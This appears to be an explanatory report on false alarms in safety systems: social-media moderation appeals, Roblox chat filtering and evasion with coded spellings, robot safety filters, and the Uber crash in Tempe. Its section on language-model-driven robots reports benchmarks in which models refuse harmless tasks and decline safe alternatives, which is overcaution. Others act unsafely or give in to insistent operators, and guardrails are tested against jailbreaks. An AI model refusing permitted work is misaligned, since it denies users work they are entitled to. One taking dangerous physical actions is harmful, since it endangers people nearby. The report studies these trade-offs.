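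Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a more elaborate system. Software looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. For new material, a classifier estimates how likely a violation is, and the system can then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a reviewer. Reviewers see severe and fast-spreading posts first. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement, probably because software has more trouble telling a threat from a joke or a news report.

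In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge removals, and platforms reversed almost 50 million such decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### Why appeals undercount wrong removals

A wrong removal appears in the appeal figures only if the user notices it, appeals and wins. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts. If 20% of the users appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, the platform restores 160 posts, and the other 840 mistakes go uncounted.

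Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 posts. That is 35% of the complaints but 3.3% of the removals. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't restore every post it removed by mistake, and that some of the posts it restored weren't removed by mistake.

A company can get a better estimate by having people re-review a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this to measure precision, the share of removals that are correct. Sometimes two reviewers judge each post and a third settles disagreements. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta used this method to estimate that about one in ten removals worldwide was wrong. That is roughly three times the share it had restored after complaints in the EU earlier that year, but the regions and dates differ, so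 the comparison is only approximate.

Appeals are also a poor guide to which rules a platform enforces badly. Facebook restored about 2.5% of the posts it had removed under its cybersecurity rules and about the same share of those it had removed for hateful conduct. But 94% of appeals against cybersecurity removals succeeded, compared with 12% for hateful conduct, because users appealed only 2.6% of cybersecurity removals and 21% of hateful conduct removals. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the users who didn't appeal had accepted a correct decision or given up.

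The reversal rate also depends on which decisions are counted. Meta later reversed 4.1% of its automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. For Facebook posts alone, the rate was higher in all 24 EU languages, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure probably includes closed accounts, which vastly outnumber removed posts and which Meta rarely restores.

### YouTube with fewer human reviewers

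In March 2020, YouTube closed moderation offices because of the Covid-19 pandemic and no longer had enough people to judge the videos its software flagged. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. YouTube chose to remove more videos and accepted lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety.

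Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and MyJoyOnline (2020) give these figures from YouTube's transparency reports:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
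| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts the first-quarter total at 5.6 million, which fits better with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

The number of wrong removals in the second quarter could be anywhere from 161,000 to 5.7 million. The lower figure is the number of videos that were reinstated. The higher figure would be right if half of all removals were mistakes, as reviewers found among the appealed videos. It is probably much too high, because people whose videos broke the rules had less reason to appeal.

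YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for most removals that no human had reviewed. Wrong removals therefore did less harm to users, which probably made them less likely to appeal. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many uploaders may not have cared about losing them.

YouTube's removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. YouTube didn't estimate how many of the additional videos were harmful, so we can't say how much protection it gained in return for the mistaken removals. Facebook, which had also sent many moderators home, removed less. Its removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and those for suicide-related content by 79%, according to Tubefilter. Unless people were posting much less of this material, more of it stayed up.

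By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that software could identify possibly harmful videos but was worse than people at deciding which ones to remove, according to Search Engine Journal. Nieman Lab (2020) quoted the newspaper's own summary that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules.

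In a later quarter, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. About 15% of appeals succeeded, compared with 50% in mid-2020. The return of human reviewers may explain much of the difference, but YouTube's classifiers and rules have also changed since then.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta decided to remove less content. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announcing that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking down a post. The filters would also search only for illegal material and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after somebody reported them.

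In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that it had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that 10% to 20% of these removals may have been wrong. The estimate leaves out large spam attacks. To make fewer mistakes, Meta later raised its thresholds for removing posts, switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and sometimes required more than one review before a removal.

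Meta tracks the harm that gets through by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts breaking a given rule. The table below also uses Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which cover the end of 2025, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to June 2026.

| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
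| January–March 2025 | Down by half in the US | On Facebook, bullying up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% and violent content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US since the effort began | Violent content up on Facebook |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Nudity and violent content up on both, bullying up on Facebook |
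| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled false positives | Violent content on Facebook down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, nudity on Instagram up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% |
| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Violent content up to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, nudity on Facebook down to 0.07–0.08% |

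A company that removes half as many posts with the same classifier will make about half as many mistakes, even though its judgement hasn't improved. Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's numbers look better partly because the company is looking for fewer violations.

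Meta's precision figures support this objection. By its own estimates, 80% to 90% of removals were correct in December 2024 and 91% to 92% in mid-2026, a modest improvement compared with a 75% cut in US mistakes. Suppose a company used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. If it cut its mistakes by 75% and 91% of its removals were correct, it would remove only about 42 posts, about 38 of them correctly, down from 85. This example mixes US and worldwide figures, so it isn't an estimate of what happened at Meta, but it illustrates how much correct removals can fall when a company cuts mistakes this sharply.

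A Danish analysis supports the same conclusion. The organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. If at most 20% of removals were wrong beforehand, eliminating every mistake would have reduced removals by at most 20%, so most of the fall must have come from something else, such as looser rules, less searching or fewer violations.

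Meta had loosened its hate speech rules at the same time, and EFF, another digital rights group, condemned the company for selectively allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The prevalence figure no longer includes posts that the new rules allow, even if they hurt people as much as before. A stable figure is therefore weak evidence that users see no more hateful conduct than before.

Violent content was about three times as prevalent on Facebook in mid-2026 as at the end of 2024. Meta attributed part of the early rise to its work on reducing mistakes. The full increase is harder to interpret because Meta changed in late 2025 how reviewers label the samples, planned to start using AI in the measurement in 2026, and attributed the 2026 rise to real-world events.

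Meta still removes millions of hateful and bullying posts, and the prevalence of most kinds of violation has changed little, despite the warning in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key policy areas. Some results suggest that Meta has improved the trade-off between missed violations and mistaken removals, rather than just reducing one by accepting more of the other. In late 2025, adjusting its detection software reduced violent content on Facebook while the rate of mistakes stayed steady, apart from the bug. In 2026, language models helped reduce nudity on Facebook without lowering overall precision. But Meta publishes only one precision figure for each platform, so its nudity classifier could have become less precise without outsiders noticing.

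Even 90% precision leaves many people with a wrongly removed post. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta counted 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together, these made up less than 0.1% of everything users posted. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates wrong removals separately for each type of violation and then adds them up, because it removes far more spam than threats and its precision differs between the two.

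### Roblox's chat filter

Facebook can leave a doubtful post up while a reviewer looks at it. But the gaming platform Roblox, where many players are children, has to check each chat message before other players see it. Roblox (2025) reports an average of 6.1 billion messages a day, or about 71,000 a second. Its text filters process each message within milliseconds, and the company trains them to err on the side of removal. The filters traditionally replaced blocked text with hash marks.

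Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content that users uploaded between February and December 2024. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) examined 2.04 million lines of chat from four popular games and found that the filter had masked at least part of 88,273 of them. That is 4.3%, more than 400 times Roblox's figure. The two figures may not be comparable, since Roblox's includes images and audio and may not count every masked word as a violation. If the filter masked part of 4.3% of all messages on Roblox, it would alter about 260 million a day.

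Kaushik and colleagues recorded only what appeared on the screen, so they couldn't tell how many of the masked words were harmless. The fan-edited Roblox Wiki reports that the filter sometimes masks words such as "hi" and "ok", but gives no rate.

The filter also lets harmful chat through. A language model flagged 7,254 of 38,856 conversations, each 50 lines long, as unsafe. The researchers checked only some of these by hand and found grooming, harassment and requests for personal information, so the share that was actually unsafe may be lower than the 19% the model flagged.

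Kaushik and colleagues studied 94 players whose messages the filter had already masked. The players split phrases across several messages, replaced letters with numbers, used code words and tried one spelling after another. One tested several spellings of "Discord", an outside chat service, before finding a description that passed, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. The filter seems to check each message with little reference to the player's earlier ones, so it can't reassemble a split phrase. The hash marks that replace masked text also make the filter easy to probe, because they show players which wording failed. The researchers chose players with a record of masked messages, so these results don't show how common evasion is.

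In March 2026, Roblox began to reword some messages in real time. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might become "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat gets a notice of the change, and the sender can still face penalties for repeated swearing. When the system flags a message by mistake, rewording does less harm than blocking because teammates still get the message. If the system misunderstands the sender, though, teammates may read something the sender never meant. At launch, the feature covered only profanity, but Roblox wants to stop replacing text with hash marks entirely.

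Roblox also added a slower stage to its filter. When its small, specialised models are uncertain about a message, a much larger model now decides. The company reports that this cut missed attempts to share or request personal information by a factor of 20. It does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%. It also gives no false positive rate for the new system, although it warns in the same announcement that very large models often produce more false positives.

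In an earlier experiment, Roblox sent players warnings and time-outs, which reduced filtered messages by 5%. Penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%. Since players can report messages that the filter misses, this second drop makes it more likely that players became more polite, rather than better at hiding what they wrote.

Roblox can't block speech before other players hear it, so a classifier assesses voice chat within 15 seconds, and players who break the rules get a warning. Roblox reports a false positive rate of 1%. Players talk for 1.1 million hours a day, so if each decision covered 15 seconds of speech, the classifier would make 264 million decisions a day. Since nearly all speech is harmless, about 2.6 million of those decisions would be wrong flags.

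### Algospeak and the next classifier

Players who type "f4" in place of a swear word are using algospeak, coded spellings and substitute words that people choose so that moderation software won't recognise them. For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), researchers built 700 examples of Covid-19 misinformation in English, with seven types of algospeak at five levels of disguise, and tested them on seven language models. As the disguise got heavier, the models detected the misinformation less often, but they also understood the coded words less well. S-shaped curves described part of this pattern. On such a curve, a small change has the most effect in the middle, so a slightly stranger spelling can sometimes determine whether a message is blocked.

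A writer who wants to be understood can therefore disguise a message only so much. But no people took part in the tests, and a community that uses the same code every day may understand it much better than a language model does. If so, evasion makes messages less difficult for real users to understand than it did for the models in the tests.

Algospeak can also degrade the data that companies use to train their next classifier. Meta and YouTube train their software on the decisions of human reviewers, who mainly see posts that the software has flagged or users have reported. A coded post that is neither flagged nor reported usually gets no label. If it does reach a reviewer who doesn't know the code, the reviewer may mark it as harmless, and the next classifier will learn to allow posts like it. YouTube's shortage of reviewers in 2020 would have made this worse, because it left fewer people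 to label new posts.

If the company bans the coded word instead, it may block harmless posts. Some Roblox players use "btc" for a common slur, but it is also the usual abbreviation for bitcoin. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos promoting eating disorders that use pictures of deer and the word "accountability", which tells insiders to post their height and weight. A classifier that treated either as a warning sign would also flag wildlife videos and advice on keeping promises. The people it was meant to stop can switch to another signal, which is why the paper calls algospeak "a self-compounding problem".

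Harmless users may adopt the codes too. Someone whose post about recovering from an eating disorder is removed might disguise the key words next time, and the classifier then has to distinguish harmless from harmful posts that use the same code. Successful appeals can correct some of the classifier's mistakes, since Roblox adds overturned decisions to its training data. But when a user rewords a post instead of appealing, Roblox doesn't get that data, and the classifier may keep blocking the original wording.

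## How safety checks stop robots that pose no danger

Nobody can undo an injury from a robot that failed to stop, so engineers design many robot safety checks around the worst thing that could happen in the next second or so. That worst case usually doesn't happen, and the robot has slowed down or stopped for someone who was never in danger.

### How a safety filter works

A robot's main controller chooses movements that get the job done. A safety filter predicts whether each planned movement could lead to an unsafe state and, if so, changes or stops it. The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) change a command only as much as necessary, so they leave safe movements unaltered. A small correction may delay the robot by only a second, but if every movement towards the goal fails the test, the robot stands still.

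Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which gives a number for each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, applies such functions to problems like making a robot walk safely across stepping stones. As *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines it, h qualifies if the robot has, in every safe state, some command u for which:

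∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here f(x) is how the state would change without a command, and g(x)u is the change the command adds. Multiplying their sum by ∇h, the slope of h, gives the rate at which h rises or falls. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The robot may therefore approach the boundary, but only more slowly as it gets closer, and it may not cross. The filter picks the command that meets this condition with the least change to the controller's original command.

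Suppose a robot has to stay 0.5 metres from people, so h is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5, and α(h) equals h, in metres per second. If someone stands still 2.5 metres away, h is 2 and the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot may approach at only 0.4 m/s, because their combined speed can't exceed 2 m/s. If the person is still walking at that speed when they get closer than 2.1 metres, the robot has to back away.

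The filter can't predict whether someone standing still will start to walk. To guarantee safety, the designer has to assume that everyone nearby is about to walk straight at the robot. The robot then moves at 0.4 m/s near a worker standing at a bench, when 2 m/s would have been safe. Designers may also have to assume the heaviest load, the most slippery floor and the largest sensor error, although these rarely occur together. Each assumption rules out more harmless movements, much as a wide safety margin makes a classifier block harmless questions.

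A designer can make the filter less strict by choosing a larger α. Doubling it in this example would raise the limit near the worker from 0.4 to 2.4 m/s, but the robot would have to brake harder at the last moment, and the guarantee fails if its brakes aren't strong enough. The designer can also certify more states as safe, which takes a better analysis of what the robot can do. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a larger certified set can make a filter less conservative, although the number of interventions also depends on how the designer builds h and the filter.

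A safety filter that makes the smallest safe change to a robot's command can leave the robot stuck. If a pillar stands exactly between the robot and its goal, the smallest safe change to "drive forward" may be "stop", even when the robot has plenty of room to go around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* analyses these unwanted resting points and cases in which the filtered system repeats the same loop forever.

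### How delay becomes distance

A factory robot's protective stop has to begin while the person is still far enough away. The method of stopping at a minimum distance, called speed and separation monitoring, was part of ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, ISO has now moved that material into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations. The current edition is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

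S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + M

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h | Speed at which the person approaches | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed at which the robot approaches the person | 1.0 m/s |
| T_r | Time to detect the person and order a stop | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Time the robot then needs to come to rest | 0.3 s |
| B | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| M | Margins, for example for errors in measuring positions | 0.20 m |

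The example values give S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres. v_h applies to the sum of the two times because the person keeps walking during both detection and braking. These values are only illustrative, and a designer has to take the exact terms and minimum values from the standard.

If detection takes half a second longer, the person covers another 0.8 metres and the robot travels another 0.5 metres before it begins to brake. The minimum distance grows by 1.3 metres, to 2.39 metres. If the stopping zone is a circle around the robot, its area grows from about 3.7 to 17.9 square metres. Many more people who are just passing by will cross the zone, and each will stop the robot.

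It is hard to reduce false stops with a slower, more accurate sensor system because the extra processing time requires a larger safety zone around the robot. Another half second of computation might help the system distinguish a person from a trolley, which would prevent some stops, but the larger zone would cause others. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether the robot stops more often for trolleys or for people walking past.

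### The freezing robot problem

A mobile robot in a crowd can't keep everyone out of a fixed zone, so it has to plan a path between people. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a safe path usually exists.

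Safety checks stop harmless robots partly because predictions of where people will be become less certain further into the future. Somebody who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 4.8 metres of where they started after three seconds. In a room with ten people, these areas soon cover the whole floor.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why better predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their current paths contains no gap. People get through crowds because they make room for each other, so a gap may open only once the robot starts to move into it.

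Trautman's planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with the likely paths for each of them, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. In the combination that is then most likely, the people and the robot all step aside a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes what people do and plans again.

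In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross six metres of floor, and they collected 488 runs over about three months. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run was counted as unsafe.

| How the robot predicted people's movements | Runs | Unsafe runs |
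|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| With cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| With cooperation and likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the planner without cooperation faced denser crowds. We can adjust for this using the results for each density. If the best planner had faced the other planner's crowds and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. That is half the other planner's rate, compared with less than a third before the adjustment. The estimate is rough because some of the densest groups contain only two or three runs.

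The planner that ignored cooperation avoided people more but was less safe, because it kept the robot close to the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. Modeling cooperation therefore improved safety while letting the robot move into the crowd, and a looser threshold alone would not have done both.

Trautman and colleagues also tested a simple planner that drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was always safe, but it stopped moving altogether when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering the robot remotely could get through denser crowds, although they found it extremely difficult above 0.8.

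Cooperation also requires people to notice the robot. Cafeteria visitors barely noticed the original version, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. A planner that relies on people stepping aside could endanger someone who is looking at a phone. That risk may be acceptable for a light robot moving at 0.3 m/s, as in the cafeteria, but not for a heavy factory arm.

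Later systems reduced freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it around that area. It reports more than 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) finds people going its way and follows them through the gaps they make, switching to another leader if one slows down. It travelled 150 metres along a crowded campus corridor, at no more than 1 m/s, and passed more than 40 people without a collision. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often the method would fail.

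### Why workers defeat machine guards

A robot that keeps stopping gives workers a reason to bypass its safety equipment. The best evidence comes from factory machines in general. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on an average of 27.2% of machines, 17.2% only for certain tasks and 10% permanently. A permanent bypass also endangers people who don't know about it.

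Workers usually defeat a safeguard because it slows a task down or prevents it. Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63.3%) as a task that led workers to do this, followed by setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). These jobs often require somebody to watch the machine move, but opening the guard stops the machine, as designed, even when the work might be safe at low speed.

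The type of safeguard seems to matter too:

| Safeguard | Respondents who said workers defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

DGUV attributes the low figure for protective devices to people generally finding them less of a hindrance. This supports the idea that interference leads to workarounds, but respondents were giving opinions about other people's behaviour. A robot's distance sensors are more like a light barrier than a door, so workers may be less tempted to bypass them, at least if false stops are rare.

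Managers also influence how often workers defeat safeguards. Respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report on the survey, puts the national total of such injuries at about 10,000 a year.

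Bypassing of protective devices may have become less common. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) consulted about a thousand safety experts and examined about 200 machines. An insurers' statement on the DGUV website says the experts' answers implied that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines were affected. But the later survey describes the 2006 result as a share of safeguards on metalworking machines. Its own estimate is 39.6% of machines in the wood and metal industries. These figures measure different things, so they can't show a decline, although 57% of the later survey's respondents believed there had been one.

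ISO's standard for interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens its guard, addresses workers' motive to defeat them. The current edition of the standard, ISO 14119, is *Safety of machinery — Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2024). A draft from ISO (2021) devotes a clause to designing machines so that workers have less motivation to defeat interlocks, then lists extra measures against tampering. The 2013 edition took a similar approach, according to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*. The designer had to check whether workers had a motive to defeat the interlock, and the machine needed no extra protection against tampering if they had none or the designer could remove it.

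Suppose a worker has to see a packaging machine run to find out why it jams. Making the door switch harder to reach doesn't solve the worker's problem. Fortress Safety, which sells interlocks, argues that making them harder to defeat just moves the problem elsewhere. A mode that runs the machine slowly with the door open, for as long as the worker holds down a button, removes most of the reason to tamper. DGUV publishes a matrix to help designers and employers assess the incentive to bypass a device. The developer of a coding agent could do the same by listing the legitimate jobs that users can't finish while the agent's safety check is on.

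### Refusals by robots that run on language models

Developers now use language models and vision-language models, which also process images, to choose a robot's actions. These models can recognise dangers that a distance sensor can't, such as pouring a liquid that will react with what is already in the beaker, but they can also refuse harmless work.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured both errors in six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. In each dangerous task, the instruction sounded ordinary but the scene made it harmful, such as when a child's toy box was the only free place to put a knife. A matching harmless task kept the scene and instruction but removed the hazard, for instance by replacing the knife with a wooden spoon. The models either answered questions about a robot or controlled a simulated robot step by step. Alt also tested versions of ten tasks that offered a safe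 way to do the job.

The table gives results for step-by-step control. For the last four models, Alt reports the share of harmless tasks left undone only as a range.

| Model | Harmless tasks left undone | Safe way available: used it | Safe way available: declined or asked | Safe way available: acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
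| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9–12% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9–12% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 9–12% | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9–12% | 23% | 11% | 66% |

The GPT models' caution prevented unsafe actions, but they also turned down most jobs they could have done safely. Claude Fable 5.2 found a safe way to do such jobs much more often. It left about as many harmless tasks undone as the three open-weight models but acted unsafely far less often, so the models differ in judgement as well as caution.

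Some harmless tasks went unfinished for reasons other than refusal. Across the models, 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks under step-by-step control followed a failed movement, and the simulator caused some of these failures. Many others ended with a question, such as whether the robot could empty a harmless liquid into the sink. The job is then on hold until somebody responds.

When a model declined a dangerous task, a simulated operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. The GPT models never gave in. When controlling the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 cases, and in another 54 after the operator insisted. A person used to wrong refusals can easily get around them by insisting, which works just as well when the refusal was right. Alt suggests requiring the operator to acknowledge the specific hazard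 before a robot accepts an override.

Tests that contain only dangerous instructions can't measure overrefusal. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found that seven models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot. On a real robot, Astra refused a dangerous task with a toaster in half of its attempts in one control mode. Its stated reason was that it couldn't verify the toaster was unplugged and cool. The refusals were correct, but the same doubt could lead it to refuse a harmless job with a toaster.

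### Separate checks and their delays

Developers can also add a separate safety check to a model-driven robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* compared six such checks in a simulated home. With the older model GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 1.67% of safe tasks when it received text and an image before planning began. RoboSafe, which examines every action just before the robot carries it out, intervened in 91%. The robot completed 64.77% of safe tasks with no check and 11.33% with RoboSafe. Since RoboSafe let only 9% through without intervening, the robot must have completed some of the others after the check made it change its plan.

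RoboSafe was also the best at stopping attacks, so the benchmark shows a trade-off. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) measured a similar trade-off by changing the thresholds of several checks. With thresholds that flagged 7 of 71 harmless robot instructions, the robot still carried out 13% to 62% of instructions with an implied danger, depending on the check. Some checks flagged a larger share of another set of harmless instructions, up to 13 of 51.

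Asking the model whether it would carry out an instruction may work better when the danger is obvious. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave Astra control of a small robot arm and three kinds of harmful household instruction. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials. But when Grover showed it the opening camera images and asked whether it would comply, it refused all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true rate of refusing harmless instructions could be as high as 20%. Grover also ran the check on recorded images, so it hasn't yet been tested on stopping a moving robot or detecting a danger that develops halfway through a job.

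Running a safety check once, before the robot moves, avoids most of the delay. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, RoboSafe added an average of 22.8 seconds to each safe task. The tested versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard, another trained classifier, took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, took almost no time and wrongly blocked only 3.36% of safe tasks, but it missed most attacks.

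Language models are far too slow for an emergency stop. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three small cloud models and 1.26 seconds for the faster setting of a model running locally. If a person and a robot approach each other at 1.6 m/s and 1.0 m/s, a detection time of 4.4 seconds alone would add 11.4 metres to the separation distance. A model ten times faster would still add 1.1 metres.

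Fixed rules are fast enough to keep up with a robot. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), rule-based checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second in 99% of cases, while a robot typically updates its movements every 1 to 100 milliseconds. But the system's monitor for violations during a task detected only 61.3% of them, because the designers chose settings to reduce false alarms. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* recommends leaving urgent stops to fixed rules on the robot and using the language model only for decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as whether to accept an instruction.

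## What self-driving and braking systems show about false alarms

When a robot arm stops for no reason, its owner usually loses only time, but a car in traffic has no safe default. If it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind may hit it. If it waits for the uncertainty to be resolved, it can block the road, including for ambulances, and if it keeps going and the obstacle is real, someone may die.

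False alarms are also hard to avoid because a car makes so many decisions. Suppose it assesses the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and one assessment in 360 million wrongly triggers the brakes. Each car then brakes needlessly only once in 10,000 hours, but three million cars driven for 300 hours a year would do so 90,000 times a year. A developer can reduce that number by making the system wait a moment to check that the obstacle is still there, but at 44 mph the car travels about 20 metres for every second it waits.

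### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

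| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Carried on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still | Carried on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | A vehicle, standing still | Carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Carried on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, standing still | Carried on |
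| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Detected an emergency but suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The same | Sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The same | Operator took the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Uber also hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. These errors used up most of the available time. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away, and steady braking at about 1.8 m/s², a quarter of the system's limit, would have stopped it before it reached her.

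The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, held off braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression." It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking that was harder than 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

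Uber told the Board that it had added the pause because false alarms could trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It had some grounds for concern about sudden stops, since another vehicle had hit an Uber test car from behind in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. These figures don't show how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

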